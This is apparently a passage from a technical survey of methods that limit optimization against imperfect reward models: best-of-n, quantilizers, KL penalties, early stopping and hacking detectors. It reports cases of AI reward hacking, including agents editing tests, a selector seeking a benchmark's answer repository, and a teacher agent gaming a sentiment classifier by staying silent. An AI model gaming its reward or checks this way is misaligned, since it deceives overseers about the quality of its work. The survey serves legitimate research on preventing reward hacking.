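| 1,000 | 0.000, 0.368, 0.632 | 4.56 | 5.91 | −5.96 |

Real quality peaks near n = 22. At n = 10, the agent takes the exploit 1% of the time, about as often as a 0.1-quantilizer, but its average quality is 0.54, compared with the quantilizer's 0.89. The difference arises because 35% of the time, none of the ten samples is better than the ordinary action. A KL-penalized agent with the same divergence as the best-of-10 agent, 0.89 nats, would do much worse than either, with a real quality of about −1.1.

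### Coverage and the cost of more samples

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, worked out how far best-of-n can fall short of some better policy π*. Their answer depends on two quantities. The first is ε, the root-mean-square difference between approval score and real quality over the reference policy's actions. The second is *coverage*, which measures how well the reference policy already represents the better policy's actions:

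$$C=\sum_a\frac{\pi^*(a)^2}{\pi_0(a)}.$$

C is the better policy's average density ratio, so a low C means good coverage. If π* always takes a single action that the reference policy takes with probability $p$, then C is $1/p$. In the worked example, C is about 10 for the policy that always takes the good action.

Let scores and qualities range from 0 to R. Once n is somewhat larger than C, the shortfall in average quality is at most a constant times

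$$\frac{R\,C\log(R/\varepsilon)}{n}+\sqrt n\,\varepsilon.$$

The first term covers the risk that n draws contain nothing as good as what π* would do, and it shrinks as n grows. The second covers exploitation, and it follows from the limit on density ratios. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error on the chosen actions is at most

$$\sqrt{\sum_a\frac{\pi_n(a)^2}{\pi_0(a)}}\;\varepsilon\le\sqrt n\,\varepsilon.$$

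The best compromise is to set n in proportion to $(RC/\varepsilon)^{2/3}$, apart from a logarithmic factor, which leaves a shortfall that shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon^{2/3}$. Huang and colleagues proved that no choice of n does better in the worst case, although other methods can achieve a shortfall proportional to ε. With ε = 0.001, the two rates are 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring constants. Choosing the best of n samples matches the faster rate if π* has a limited *maximum* density ratio as well as a limited average one. This holds when every answer is either right or wrong and the reference policy is right reasonably often.

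These results describe the worst cases, which involve rare actions with badly inflated scores. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) examines which approval models produce such cases when each answer is either right or wrong. At large n, the result depends on whether right or wrong answers dominate the very top of the score range.

Huang and colleagues' alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, separates the number of samples from the amount of pressure. It aims for the policy

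$$\pi(a)=\pi_0(a)\,\max\Big\{0,\ \frac{A(a)-\lambda}{\beta}\Big\},$$

which is the optimum under a chi-squared penalty of strength β. The agent draws n candidates and uses their scores to find the λ that makes the probabilities sum to one. It then goes through a set of candidates in random order and accepts each with a probability proportional to the fraction in the formula. It takes the first one it accepts, or one extra draw if it accepts none. No action's density ratio can rise much above R/β, however many candidates the agent draws, so extra draws make the agent follow the target policy more closely without making that policy more extreme. With β tuned to ε and C, the method achieves the best possible rate.

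It doesn't solve the worked example. At the best β, about 0.10, the agent takes the exploit 2.9% of the time and real quality is 0.68. That is barely above the 0.66 of best-of-22, because the exploit scores higher than the good action and so still has three times its density ratio.

In the experiments, the pessimistic method showed a clear benefit mainly with poor reward models. The researchers had the small language model Phi-3-Mini answer school mathematics questions and drew up to 8,192 responses to each. With the weakest reward model, best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to a single response, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%. With the largest reward model, the gains were 13.1% for best-of-n and 12.4% for the pessimistic method. Many of the differences across the three benchmarks were within the margin of error. The comparison also favored the pessimistic method, since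 the researchers picked its best β but fixed n at 8,192 for best-of-n.

### Sampling softly among the candidates

Another way to rely less on the top score is to choose among the candidates at random, with better odds for higher scores. In soft best-of-n, the subject of *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), the agent takes candidate $i$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{sA_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^n e^{sA_j}}.$$

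When the sharpness $s$ is zero, the agent follows the reference policy. As $s$ grows, its behavior approaches ordinary best-of-n. If $s$ stays fixed while $n$ grows, its behavior approaches the KL-penalized policy with $\beta = 1/s$.

Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, analyzed the method for scores between 0 and 1. In their proof, no action's density ratio exceeds

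$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)e^{-s}},$$

which is always below $e^s$. With s = 3 the limit is 6.9 for 10 candidates and 16.9 for 100, and it stays below 20.1 for any number. Softening therefore makes extra candidates less dangerous, as long as the scores are bounded.

Softening backfires with the raw scores of the worked example. When s = 2 and the agent has ten candidates, softening prevents more than half of the agent's good choices but almost none of its bad ones. If one candidate is the good action and nine are ordinary, the agent takes the good action 45% of the time. If one is the exploit instead, the agent takes it 98% of the time.

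Aminian and colleagues avoid this problem by *calibrating* the scores, which means replacing each score with its quantile under the reference policy. The ordinary action, the good action and the exploit occupy quantile ranges centered on 0.45, 0.9495 and 0.9995, so the exploit scores only slightly higher than the good action. With s = 12 and many candidates, the agent's real quality is then 0.78, whereas with raw scores and many candidates it could never exceed 0.11. Like quantilization, calibration makes the size of an extreme score irrelevant. However, finding the quantiles takes extra scoring, and the researchers scored 256 responses to every prompt in their experiments.

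Those experiments used a language model with 1 billion parameters, prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, and GPT-4o as the judge of harmlessness. Ordinary best-of-n improved steadily up to 256 samples with a strong reward model, but eventually got worse with a weak one. Softening reduced that decline, though the scores in that test varied by only about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. InferenceTimePessimism performed about as well in the same setting but was harder to tune.

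The benefit was also small for robot actions. Khattar and colleagues tried four levels of sharpness with 75 candidate movements at each decision. No single level was best for both completing tasks and avoiding safety violations under every type of verifier error.

### Whether best-of-n is suboptimal

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach a friendlier verdict on best-of-n than Huang and colleagues, although Block worked on both papers. They measure success by *win rate*, the probability that the agent's action is better than one from the reference policy, with ties counting as half. They measure the approval model's error by $e$, roughly the share of pairs of ordinary actions that it ranks in the wrong order. The shortfall in win rate is then at most a constant times

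$$n\,e\log\frac1e+\sum_a\max\{0,\ \pi^*(a)-m\,\pi_0(a)\},\qquad m=\frac{n}{\log(1/e)}.$$

The second term is the part of π* that n draws can't reproduce. Apart from the logarithm, no method that only samples and scores can give a better guarantee, so best-of-n with a well-chosen n is close to optimal. They also show that the chi-squared method of Huang and colleagues can be arbitrarily worse on this measure.

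The two results are compatible because win rate doesn't measure how bad a loss is. Huang and colleagues' worst cases rely on rare actions that greatly affect average quality but barely affect the win rate. In the worked example, the approval model misranks only 0.2% of pairs, and at n = 100 the agent beats the reference policy 86% of the time. Its average quality is still below zero, because a loss can mean corrupting users' data. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) makes a similar point about win rates measured by the flawed score itself. By that measure, best-of-n wins n/(n + 1) of comparisons, which approaches 1 as n grows, even while its shortfall in real quality increases.

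Aminian and colleagues reach a different result from Huang and colleagues, even though both use average quality. Their bound for best-of-n falls as n grows and then levels off.

| Analysis | Measure of success | Measure of the approval model's error | Bound as n becomes large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Average real quality | Mean squared error under the reference policy | Rises with the square root of n |
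| Aminian and colleagues | Average calibrated quality | Largest squared error on any response | Falls and levels off |
| Sriraman and Block | Win rate | Share of misranked pairs | Rises with n |

A bound based on the largest error anywhere need not rise as the agent searches further, since it already allows for the worst error the agent could find. But it may be too loose to be useful. Aminian and colleagues give a numerical example in which the reference policy produces a best response 5% of the time and the agent draws 256 samples. The formulas limit the shortfall to about 9 for best-of-n and, with an error rate of 5%, to about 5 for the soft version. Because a shortfall on their scale can never exceed 1, neither bound guarantees anything, though the comparison suggests that some softening can help.

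Win rate is a reasonable standard for steps whose worst outcome is a clumsy sentence, but average quality is a better standard for steps that can destroy something. A large n is risky when judged by average quality.

Sriraman and Block also offer a variant whose guarantee doesn't weaken with more samples. The agent draws n candidates and chooses at random from the top n/M. This is a sampled quantilizer with q = 1/M, and drawing more candidates brings it closer to an exact quantilizer. Developers have to choose M, and Sriraman and Block expect plain best-of-n to remain the usual choice where the guarantee isn't needed.

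### Lowering the scores of unfamiliar candidates

All of these methods treat two actions alike if they have the same score and reference probability, even if one is routine and the other is bizarre. *From Curiosity to Caution* tries to tell them apart. The researchers sample typical responses from the reference policy and train a small network, the predictor, to reproduce the reward model's internal activations on those responses. The predictor is accurate on familiar responses but should fail on unfamiliar ones, so its squared error is used to measure how unfamiliar a response is. The agent subtracts a multiple of this error from each candidate's score and takes the candidate with the highest result. Training the predictor requires prompts but no labels, and calculating the error for a candidate takes about as much computation as scoring it.

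The researchers tested this with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small reward model and up to 512 samples per question. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and then also applied it to harder mathematics (MATH-500) and to varied reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard). The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best n and at n = 512:

| Selection by | GSM8K, best n | GSM8K, n = 512 | MATH-500, best n | MATH-500, n = 512 | BigBench-Hard, best n | BigBench-Hard, n = 512 |
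|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Reward model and penalty | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |

The penalty removed most of the decline on GSM8K. On the other two benchmarks, the agent did best when it ignored the reward model and took the most familiar response, so using the reward model hurt performance there. Part of the penalty's benefit may come from formatting. On one question, the response that the reward model ranked first out of 1,000 was a long, wrong solution that didn't use the required answer format, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. On a different question, the penalty moved a short, correct answer in the right format from 976th to first.

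A predictor trained to match a randomly initialized network instead of the reward model reached at most 74.9% on GSM8K at n = 512, compared with 81.0% for the main design in the same test. Larger predictors did slightly worse than small ones, apparently because they learned to reproduce the activations for strange responses too. Results were similar over a fairly wide range of penalty strengths, so the penalty needed little tuning.

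The researchers consider Huang and colleagues' method too conservative because it discourages all unusual responses, including good ones. Their own penalty has a milder form of the same problem, since it would count against an unusual action that an agent may need in a rare emergency. It might also fail to penalize an exploit made of familiar parts, such as a routine command run in the wrong directory.

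### Selecting at run time and training on the selections

Selecting among samples at run time doesn't change the agent's underlying model, and the limit of n applies separately at each step. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) tested this with a language model as the selector. A judge examined 2,300 attempts that had passed their tasks' automatic checks and found reward hacking, such as editing the tests, in 17. No best-of-n setting differed significantly from its baseline. In one of the 17, the selector chose a shortcut that involved trying to reach the benchmark's public code repository, on the reasoning that the code probably defined the expected answer.

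This is encouraging about one kind of hacking, but it is weaker evidence about exploits of the selector. The researchers left out failed attempts because those receive no reward, so the count would not include an action that the selector rated highly but that ruined the task.

Run-time selection uses a lot of compute, since the agent generates n actions for every one it takes, and it also causes delays. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a voice assistant that could not use best-of-n live, because the selector needs complete candidates and the assistant has to start speaking before it has finished a reply. The developers instead scored the model's turns in real dialogues, resampled the lowest-scoring ones, and trained the model to prefer the best alternative to the worst. Training on such pairs doesn't reproduce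 the best-of-n policy exactly, so density ratios are no longer guaranteed to stay at or below n.

*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) trains a model to match the distribution of best-of-n choices, so that drawing one sample replaces drawing n and choosing the best. The method then repeats the process with a recent copy of the model as the new starting point.

Repeating the training multiplies the optimization pressure, as it does with quantilization. Let $F$ be the share of the reference policy's actions that score at or below some level. After one round of perfect imitation, the share is $F^n$. The second round raises this to the power $n$, giving $F^{n^2}$, and after $k$ rounds the model behaves like best-of-$n^k$. In the worked example, one round with $n = 10$ gives a real quality of 0.54, two rounds give −0.05 and three give −5.96. Three rounds take only 30 draws per situation,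 while selecting the best of 1,000 at run time takes 1,000. The number of draws required discourages a very large $n$ at run time, but repeated training removes that obstacle.

*Faster WIND* (2024) describes the repeated process as approaching the equilibrium of a game in which two policies compete for the higher win rate. The resulting policy is approximately one that beats every other. If a fixed approval score decides the winner and nothing keeps the policy near its starting point, that policy always takes the highest-scoring action, which in the worked example is the exploit. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) treats a single round's inability to do better than best-of-n of the starting model as a limitation. That limit is useful to a developer who distrusts the approval model, and it remains as long as every round draws its candidates from the original reference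 policy.

*An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* also covers models trained to supply candidates for best-of-n at run time. Such a model learns to mix its best responses with more varied ones, because only the selected response counts. If the training reward comes from a more reliable source than the selector's score, the model can learn to compensate for the selector's mistakes. But n then limits optimization only relative to the trained model, which may propose exploits more often than the original reference policy.

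## Stopping training early

Every training update moves the agent a little further towards high approval scores, so the number of updates is a measure of optimization pressure. Early stopping limits that number. It needs no change to the training method and saves compute, but the developer has to know when to stop, which the approval score does not show.

### How pressure builds up with each update

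In the unpenalized runs of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of updates, so its square root, d, grew roughly linearly. The formula for gold scores can therefore be rewritten in terms of updates. If the gold score peaks after T updates, the gain after xT updates is x(1 − log x) times the gain at the peak.

Stopping at half the peak time keeps 85% of the gain, and stopping at 1.5 times the peak time keeps 89%. Larger errors are worse when training runs too long than when it stops too early. Training for twice the peak time keeps 61% of the gain, and by 2.7 times the peak time the gain is gone. Stopping much too early can still leave the agent undertrained, as happened in one pilot with learned approval.

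An idealized kind of training shows why the number of updates can act like a KL penalty. Suppose each update chooses the policy with the highest average approval minus b times its divergence from the policy just before that update. Each update then multiplies every action's probability by exp(A/b) and rescales. After k updates,

$$\pi_k(a)\propto\pi_0(a)\,e^{kA(a)/b},$$

which is exactly the optimum under a penalty with β = b/k. Doubling the number of updates has the same effect as halving β. With b = 20, training in the worked example passes through the KL-penalized policies already described. Real quality is near its peak after 10 updates (β = 2), and after 40 (β = 0.5) the agent takes the exploit a fifth of the time.

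The simplest policy gradient method instead adjusts the parameter behind each action's probability in proportion to how often the agent takes that action, so training reinforces rare actions slowly at first. In the worked example, the good action reaches 90% probability while the exploit is still near 0.1%, and real quality is about 0.89, far better than with any KL penalty. The exploit eventually takes over, but only after more than a hundred times as much training. This calculation covers a single situation and gives each action its own parameter, but a language model uses the same parameters in every situation. An exploit that is common in one situation can therefore spread to others where it was rare.

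### Whether a KL penalty does more than stop training

Gao and colleagues tested the equivalence by training with several penalty strengths, using a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. At a given KL divergence, the gold score was the same for every penalty strength. A stronger penalty only made the gold score level off earlier. But the penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. They therefore left it out of all their other runs.

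They warned that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters (the training algorithm's settings), most of which they had left at their defaults. Their algorithm, PPO, has a built-in limit on how far the policy moves from a recent version of itself, which slows its divergence from the starting policy. They could not explain why this limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty.

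Later work doesn't settle whether a KL penalty is equivalent to early stopping. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* states the opposite, that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given divergence, though training may take more steps to reach it. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that periodically resetting the penalty's reference policy led training to regions where the reward model was more accurate, and improved results on a summarization task. If so, the path the policy takes during training matters as well as how far it moves. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, found that early stopping gave higher win rates than a tuned KL penalty on both datasets they tried, using a standard reward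 model and Llama2-7B. Neither study repeated the 2022 test of whole curves, so the equivalence remains a finding from one setup.

Even if early stopping and a divergence penalty reach the same policies, they differ in practice. One training run with saved checkpoints provides many stopping points to compare, while each value of the penalty coefficient β needs its own run. But early stopping depends on a signal to stop, and without one the policy keeps diverging. A large enough penalty makes the divergence level off even if training continues.

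### Signals for when to stop

The most direct way to decide when to stop is to have people judge a sample of the agent's actions at each checkpoint, and to keep those judgments out of the training data. This is expensive because the differences are small. Telling a win rate of 52% from one of 50% takes about 2,500 comparisons per checkpoint. Rare exploits are also easy to miss. In the idealized training above, an audit of 100 actions has a 34% chance of including an exploit after 10 updates, when quality is near its peak. After 23 updates, when average quality reaches zero, the chance is 92%.

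An audit also fails if the auditors make the same mistakes as the approval model. Gao and colleagues mention a simulated robot hand, trained on human feedback, that learned only to appear to grasp a ball, so people watching it would have reported progress.

Consulting a second approval model takes fewer resources. The textbook describes an experiment that split a preference dataset in half, using one half to train the reward model for training and the other to train a separate test model. If the first model's score keeps rising while the second's falls, the agent is probably exploiting errors that the two models don't share. However, each model gets only half the labels, and both halves come from the same overseers. Gao and colleagues warn that reward models may be substantially correlated. If both models overrate the same exploit, both scores rise, and comparing them won't reveal it.

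A divergence budget stops training when the measured KL divergence reaches a preset number of nats, and it needs no labels. The right number is hard to choose. In the 2022 experiments, policy size barely affected the divergence at which performance peaked, so a developer might calibrate the budget on a smaller agent. The reward model did affect that divergence, so each new approval model would need a new calibration. Even a well-calibrated budget can miss an exploit that was rare at first but became common while divergence was still low.

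Signs inside the reward model can show that the agent's outputs have become unusual. Miao and colleagues built a reward model that first compresses each response into a short list of numbers, typically 128 or 256, and computes the score from that list. Training penalizes the model for keeping information that doesn't help to predict human preferences. Their test for hacking then has four steps:

1. Record the mean and covariance of these lists for responses from the starting policy.
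2. For each new response, calculate the Mahalanobis distance from that mean, which measures distance relative to the usual spread in each direction.
3. Flag the response if a distance that large would occur less than 1% of the time among ordinary responses, assuming a normal distribution.
4. Track the share of flagged responses during training.

In experiments with four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the share stayed low early on and then rose sharply as hacking appeared. The early stopping that beat the KL penalty also used this share as its signal. The method requires the special reward model, at least as a monitor, because outliers in a standard reward model's internal representation did not reliably correspond to hacked responses.

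GPT-4 decided which responses counted as hacked by looking for severe repetition, excessive caution and irrelevant content, which are all conspicuous failures. A patch that looks like ordinary good code but corrupts users' data might go undetected, and an excellent but unusual action might be mistaken for hacking.

The size of the training gradient is another possible signal. In one of Ackermann and colleagues' runs, a small model learned school mathematics from a language-model judge, and the gradient grew just as the model began to fool the judge and its true reward collapsed. They argue that hacks often occur at sharp peaks of the score, where a small change in the output changes the score a lot. They used this idea to design a penalty on large gradients, not a stopping rule, and their argument doesn't cover errors spread over a wide, flat region of the score.

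### A stopping rule with a guarantee

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a rule that provably stops training before real quality falls, provided the developer knows how wrong the score can be. The paper describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, counting later occurrences less. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all possible policies form a solid with flat faces. For a single step with three actions, the points form a triangle whose corners are the policies that always take the same action.

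Average approval and average real quality each rise steadily in a fixed direction across this solid, and θ is the angle between the two directions. Training that starts inside the solid first moves straight towards higher approval, and if θ is less than 90°, real quality rises too. When training reaches a face, it can't go through, so it turns and follows the face in whichever direction still raises approval. The new direction may lower real quality. Training turns again at each further face, and after each turn approval rises more slowly per unit of distance.

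Let G be the fastest possible rise in approval per unit of distance. If an update moves at an angle φ to the approval direction, approval rises at the rate G cos φ. The direction of real quality could be a further θ away, so quality is certain to rise only if φ + θ is below 90°, or equivalently if cos φ is greater than sin θ. The rule is therefore to stop before the first update for which

$$\frac{\text{gain in approval}}{\text{distance moved}}<G\sin\theta.$$

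With θ = 30°, for example, training stops once approval rises at less than half its fastest possible rate. If the rate only falls during training, no other stopping point on the same path has a better worst case. If the rate sometimes rises again, the rule may stop at a worse point but still prevents overoptimization. If the true angle is larger than the developer's θ, the guarantee fails, and the result can be as bad as it would be without a stopping rule.

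Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small simulated environments such as grid worlds. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments, and the stopping rule prevented the fall every time. But compared with training to the end, stopping early reduced true reward by an average of about 10% in randomly generated environments and 44% in one where the agent had to walk along a cliff. The averages include the runs in which stopping helped, so the rule makes sense mainly where avoiding a decline matters more than average performance. The researchers also found less overoptimization in agents that gave less weight to later rewards, which is mildly encouraging for myopic optimization, but the correlation was only 0.07.

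In the worked example, the rule would stop training before the first update, even though mild pressure improves quality there. After subtracting their averages, the approval scores are (−4/3, −1/3, 5/3) and the real qualities are (3, 4, −7). The angle between them is about 156°, and no movement is certain to be safe at 90° or more. The angle gives the exploit as much weight as the ordinary action, so it doesn't reflect how rarely the reference policy takes the exploit, which is that policy's main advantage.

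Karwowski and colleagues suggest using the stopping rule to decide when to collect better information about the true reward, after which training can continue with a smaller θ. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit of retraining the reward model on fresh feedback between rounds. If α and β in their formula stay the same in every round and the distances d add up, dividing a total distance d into k rounds adds βd log k to the gold score. Covering the distance to the original peak in two rounds would then raise the gold score 69% more than covering it in one. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail for very short rounds.

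### Checking each piece of experience

A developer can reject only the experiences that would make the agent worse, instead of stopping all training. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) presents such a filter, called MCVL, for agents that learn from a store of past actions and rewards. When a new reward differs noticeably from what the agent's learned reward model predicts, MCVL trains two temporary copies of the agent, one with the new experience and one without. It then scores both copies by the agent's current estimate of future reward, which stays fixed during the comparison. MCVL adds the new experience to the store only if it doesn't lower the score.

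In one test, the agent is supposed to push a box upward, but a cell at the bottom gives a false reward of 5. An ordinary learner pressed that cell repeatedly and moved the box down. MCVL rejected the experience that led there. In a variant where collecting the extra reward didn't interfere with the task, MCVL accepted all the experience and learned the best policy. Across four grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks, MCVL performed about as well as an agent trained on the true reward, while the ordinary learners hacked the reward. MCVL took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long to train on the robot tasks.

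If the estimate of future reward is always within ε of the true value, accepting an experience can lower the true performance of the trained copy by at most 2ε, compared with leaving it out. This limit applies to each decision separately, so small losses could add up over many decisions.

The look-ahead is essential, because comparing the agent before and after a single gradient update did not reliably prevent hacking. The agent's behavior changed only once it already estimated the hack to be better. MCVL also needs initial data without hacks. Without pretraining on such data, it did no better than the ordinary learner, though 300 pretraining steps were enough in the box task.

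That requirement is a serious obstacle for step-level approval. MCVL catches rewards that conflict with the agent's learned values. A learned approval model may overrate an exploit from the start, and an evaluator trained on its scores would reproduce the error. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that the filter would accept hacks that its evaluator already rates highly. The check would need a separate evaluator without that error, and under MONA it would have to compare approval of the current step instead of future reward. Nobody has yet tested it on language models.

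### One stopping time for many kinds of step

An agent that writes code, clicks on links and sends messages may do each of these best at a different point in training. In Miao and colleagues' experiments, agents trained with the compressed reward model did not get worse late in training on prompts that tested helpfulness, but they still got somewhat worse on those that tested harmlessness. A single stopping time would be a compromise between helpfulness and harmlessness.

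The gold-score formula gives a rough estimate of how much gain is lost by using one stopping point for different kinds of step. Suppose two kinds offer equal gains but peak after 100 and 300 updates. Stopping at 100 gets the full gain on the first and 70% on the second. Stopping at 300 gets the full gain on the second but leaves the first worse than before training, by 30% of its possible gain. The best compromise, near 132 updates, gets 95% and 80%.

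A developer can audit each kind of step separately and stop training on any kind whose quality starts to fall. Training on the remaining kinds still changes the same model, so quality on the dropped ones can keep falling, and the developer has to keep auditing them.

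## What the reference policy must be like

A KL penalty, a quantilizer and best-of-n sampling all reweight the reference policy's actions, so their safety depends on that policy. Good actions must be much more common in it than exploits, and common enough for a modest amount of selection to find them. The policy's probabilities must also be accurate for unusual actions, which is the hardest condition to meet when the reference policy is a learned model.

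### How rare exploits have to be

Suppose the reference policy in the worked example takes the exploit 1% of the time instead of 0.1%, and the ordinary action 89.1% of the time instead of 90%. The 0.1-quantilizer now takes the exploit 10% of the time, as in the similar case considered earlier, so its real quality falls from 0.89 to −0.10. The other methods fail too:

| Method | Real quality, exploit at 0.1% | Real quality, exploit at 1% |
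|---|---|---|
| Reference policy alone | 0.09 | −0.001 |
| KL penalty, β = 2 | 0.11 | −0.26 |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 0.89 | −0.10 |
| Best of 10 | 0.54 | −0.37 |

Any amount of selection now makes the agent worse than the reference policy, because the good action is only 9.9 times as common as the exploit and would have to be ten times as common to outweigh the exploit's harm. The ratio and the outcome are the same if the exploit goes back to 0.1% and the good action becomes ten times rarer.

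A developer can search harder when the reference policy produces exploits less often. If the exploit makes up 0.01% of the policy's actions, the 0.1-quantilizer's real quality is 0.98, and a 0.01-quantilizer's is 0.89. But to be 95% confident that exploits make up less than 0.1% of the policy's actions, a developer has to check about 3,000 actions and find no exploits. For 0.01%, it takes about 30,000.

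### When the reference policy imitates a trusted person

Suppose a trusted person never takes the exploit, and takes the ordinary action 90.1% of the time and the good action 9.9% of the time. A model trained to imitate this person ends up with the original probabilities of the worked example, including 0.1% for the exploit. The model is nearly perfect by the usual training measure, the divergence of the person from the model, which is 0.001 nats. That measure averages over the person's actions, so a small probability on an action the person never takes barely increases it. A 0.01-quantilizer built on the model takes the exploit 10% of the time. Its divergence is 2.45 nats from the model but infinite from the person, who never takes the exploit.

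*RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that this gap remains even for an ideal imitator with unlimited computing power. The imitator gives every computable way the person might behave a prior weight of $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the length in bits of the program that computes that behavior, and updates these weights by Bayes' rule on the person's past actions. This is Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor.

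The theorem is about moments when something happens for the first time. Let $E$ be an event that has never occurred before, and let $U$ be the utility that the agent maximizes, such as the sum of its rewards. When $E$ occurs, there is a policy that achieves nearly the highest possible expected utility and whose total divergence from the imitator, over the whole rest of the run, is at most

$$\Delta\log 2,\qquad \Delta=K(U)+K(E)+K(u)+d.$$

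Here $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something, $u$ is a number that sets how much utility to aim for, and $d$ is a constant. (The published bound divides by log 2 instead of multiplying, which makes it looser.)

The proof constructs a double for every program in the imitator's mixture. The double behaves like the original until $E$ happens, then searches for a policy with high utility. It needs at most Δ extra bits, so its prior weight is at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the original's. The two programs make identical predictions before $E$, so data from before $E$ can't change their relative weights. When $E$ happens, the imitator therefore assigns probability at least $2^{-\Delta}$ to the person starting to maximize $U$. An agent that does so incurs a penalty of at most Δ log 2 nats.

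The bound doesn't depend on how careful the person is or how much data the imitator has seen. As data accumulates, the simplest event that hasn't yet occurred becomes more complex, but Cohen and colleagues prove that its complexity grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity. For instance, reaching a round number of steps is always a new event with a short description. An agent can also imitate the person until such an event occurs and save its divergence budget for afterwards.

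The theorem shows that a high-utility policy can have a small KL divergence from the reference policy. To conclude that this policy is harmful, we must also assume that near-maximal utility requires unacceptable behavior, such as seizing control of the reward, and that the agent is clever enough to find it. The size of the constant $d$ matters too. Cohen and colleagues call it small, since it covers only a search procedure, Bayes' rule and a few conditions. But if all of this took 100 bytes, the bound would be about 550 nats. An agent allowed 0.01 nats per token over 100,000 tokens has a budget of 1,000 nats, well above that bound, but we can infer little from the bound about an agent limited to a few nats for one step.

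Other measures of distance can be worse than KL divergence. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. Cohen and colleagues show that under a limit on this distance, only actions that maximize expected utility become more likely, even if the reference policy is the trusted person. In the worked example, a limit of 0.1 would let the agent take the exploit 10% of the time, although the person never does. Any finite limit on KL divergence from the person would rule out the exploit.

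### The silent teacher

The experiment in the same paper used much smaller budgets. The language model Mixtral-8x7B wrote the student's side of a 256-token conversation, and an agent built on Mixtral wrote the teacher's. A small classifier rated the positive sentiment of each student reply from 0 to 1, and the agent received that rating as its reward. The agent's architecture kept its total divergence from Mixtral within 10 or 20 nats per conversation. Cohen and colleagues had first tried a fixed penalty per token, but it was either too weak once the agent found a rewarding strategy or too strong for the agent to learn anything.

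With a budget of 20 nats, the agent, acting as the teacher, learned to say nothing. This led the student to say nothing too, which the classifier rated as neutral, worth 0.5, and empty turns are so short that many fit into one conversation. The agent also stopped leaving blank lines between turns, which made room for more. With 10 nats, it could only partly silence the student, and it spent nearly its whole budget doing so. GPT-3.5 judged the original Mixtral teacher better than the 10-nat agent in 85% of comparisons and better than the 20-nat agent in 89%.

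Most of the divergence came in the first few turns. Once the transcript contained several empty lines, Mixtral itself predicted more of them, so continuing to send them added almost no divergence. When the researchers doubled the conversation's length and kept the total budget fixed, the share of empty replies stayed about the same for the 10-nat agent and rose for the 20-nat agent.

Ten nats can overcome a rarity of one in 22,000, but Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence. The agent was therefore probably further from real human behavior than from Mixtral, though this is a plausible guess that the experiment didn't measure. The experiment also doesn't test whether reward-maximizing policies are simple in general, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its reward.

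The agent earned reward over the whole conversation, whereas a myopic agent would earn nothing for setting up a pattern that increases reward later. But myopic training doesn't solve the whole problem, because a language model's predictions depend on the transcript so far. One bad step can make similar steps more likely under the reference policy itself, so the agent can repeat them without diverging further from that policy.

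### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the imitator with a pessimistic one. It considers only the plausible hypotheses about the person, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns, rather than averaging over all hypotheses. These probabilities usually sum to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a person for help.

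Suppose three hypotheses remain at some step (the numbers are invented):

| | Ordinary | Good | Exploit | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 0.878 | 0.120 | 0.002 | – |
| Hypothesis 2 | 0.8995 | 0.100 | 0.0005 | – |
| Hypothesis 3 | 0.920 | 0.080 | 0 | – |
| Pessimistic imitator | 0.878 | 0.080 | 0 | 0.042 |

One plausible hypothesis under which the person never takes the exploit is enough to rule out the exploit. If the true description of the person is among the plausible hypotheses, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does. Any policy's divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the person, so a limit on the first also limits the second. The true description stays in the plausible set with probability at least 1 − δ if it had some prior weight and the threshold for discarding hypotheses is low enough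 for the chosen δ.

The agent takes up human attention by asking for help. The sum of the cubes of the help probabilities over all time is finite, so requests become rare, but their total number has no limit. For example, a help probability that shrinks as $t^{-0.4}$ satisfies this condition and still produces about 6,600 requests in the first million steps. The agent will also avoid some good actions because one hypothesis excludes them, which limits how far it can surpass the person.

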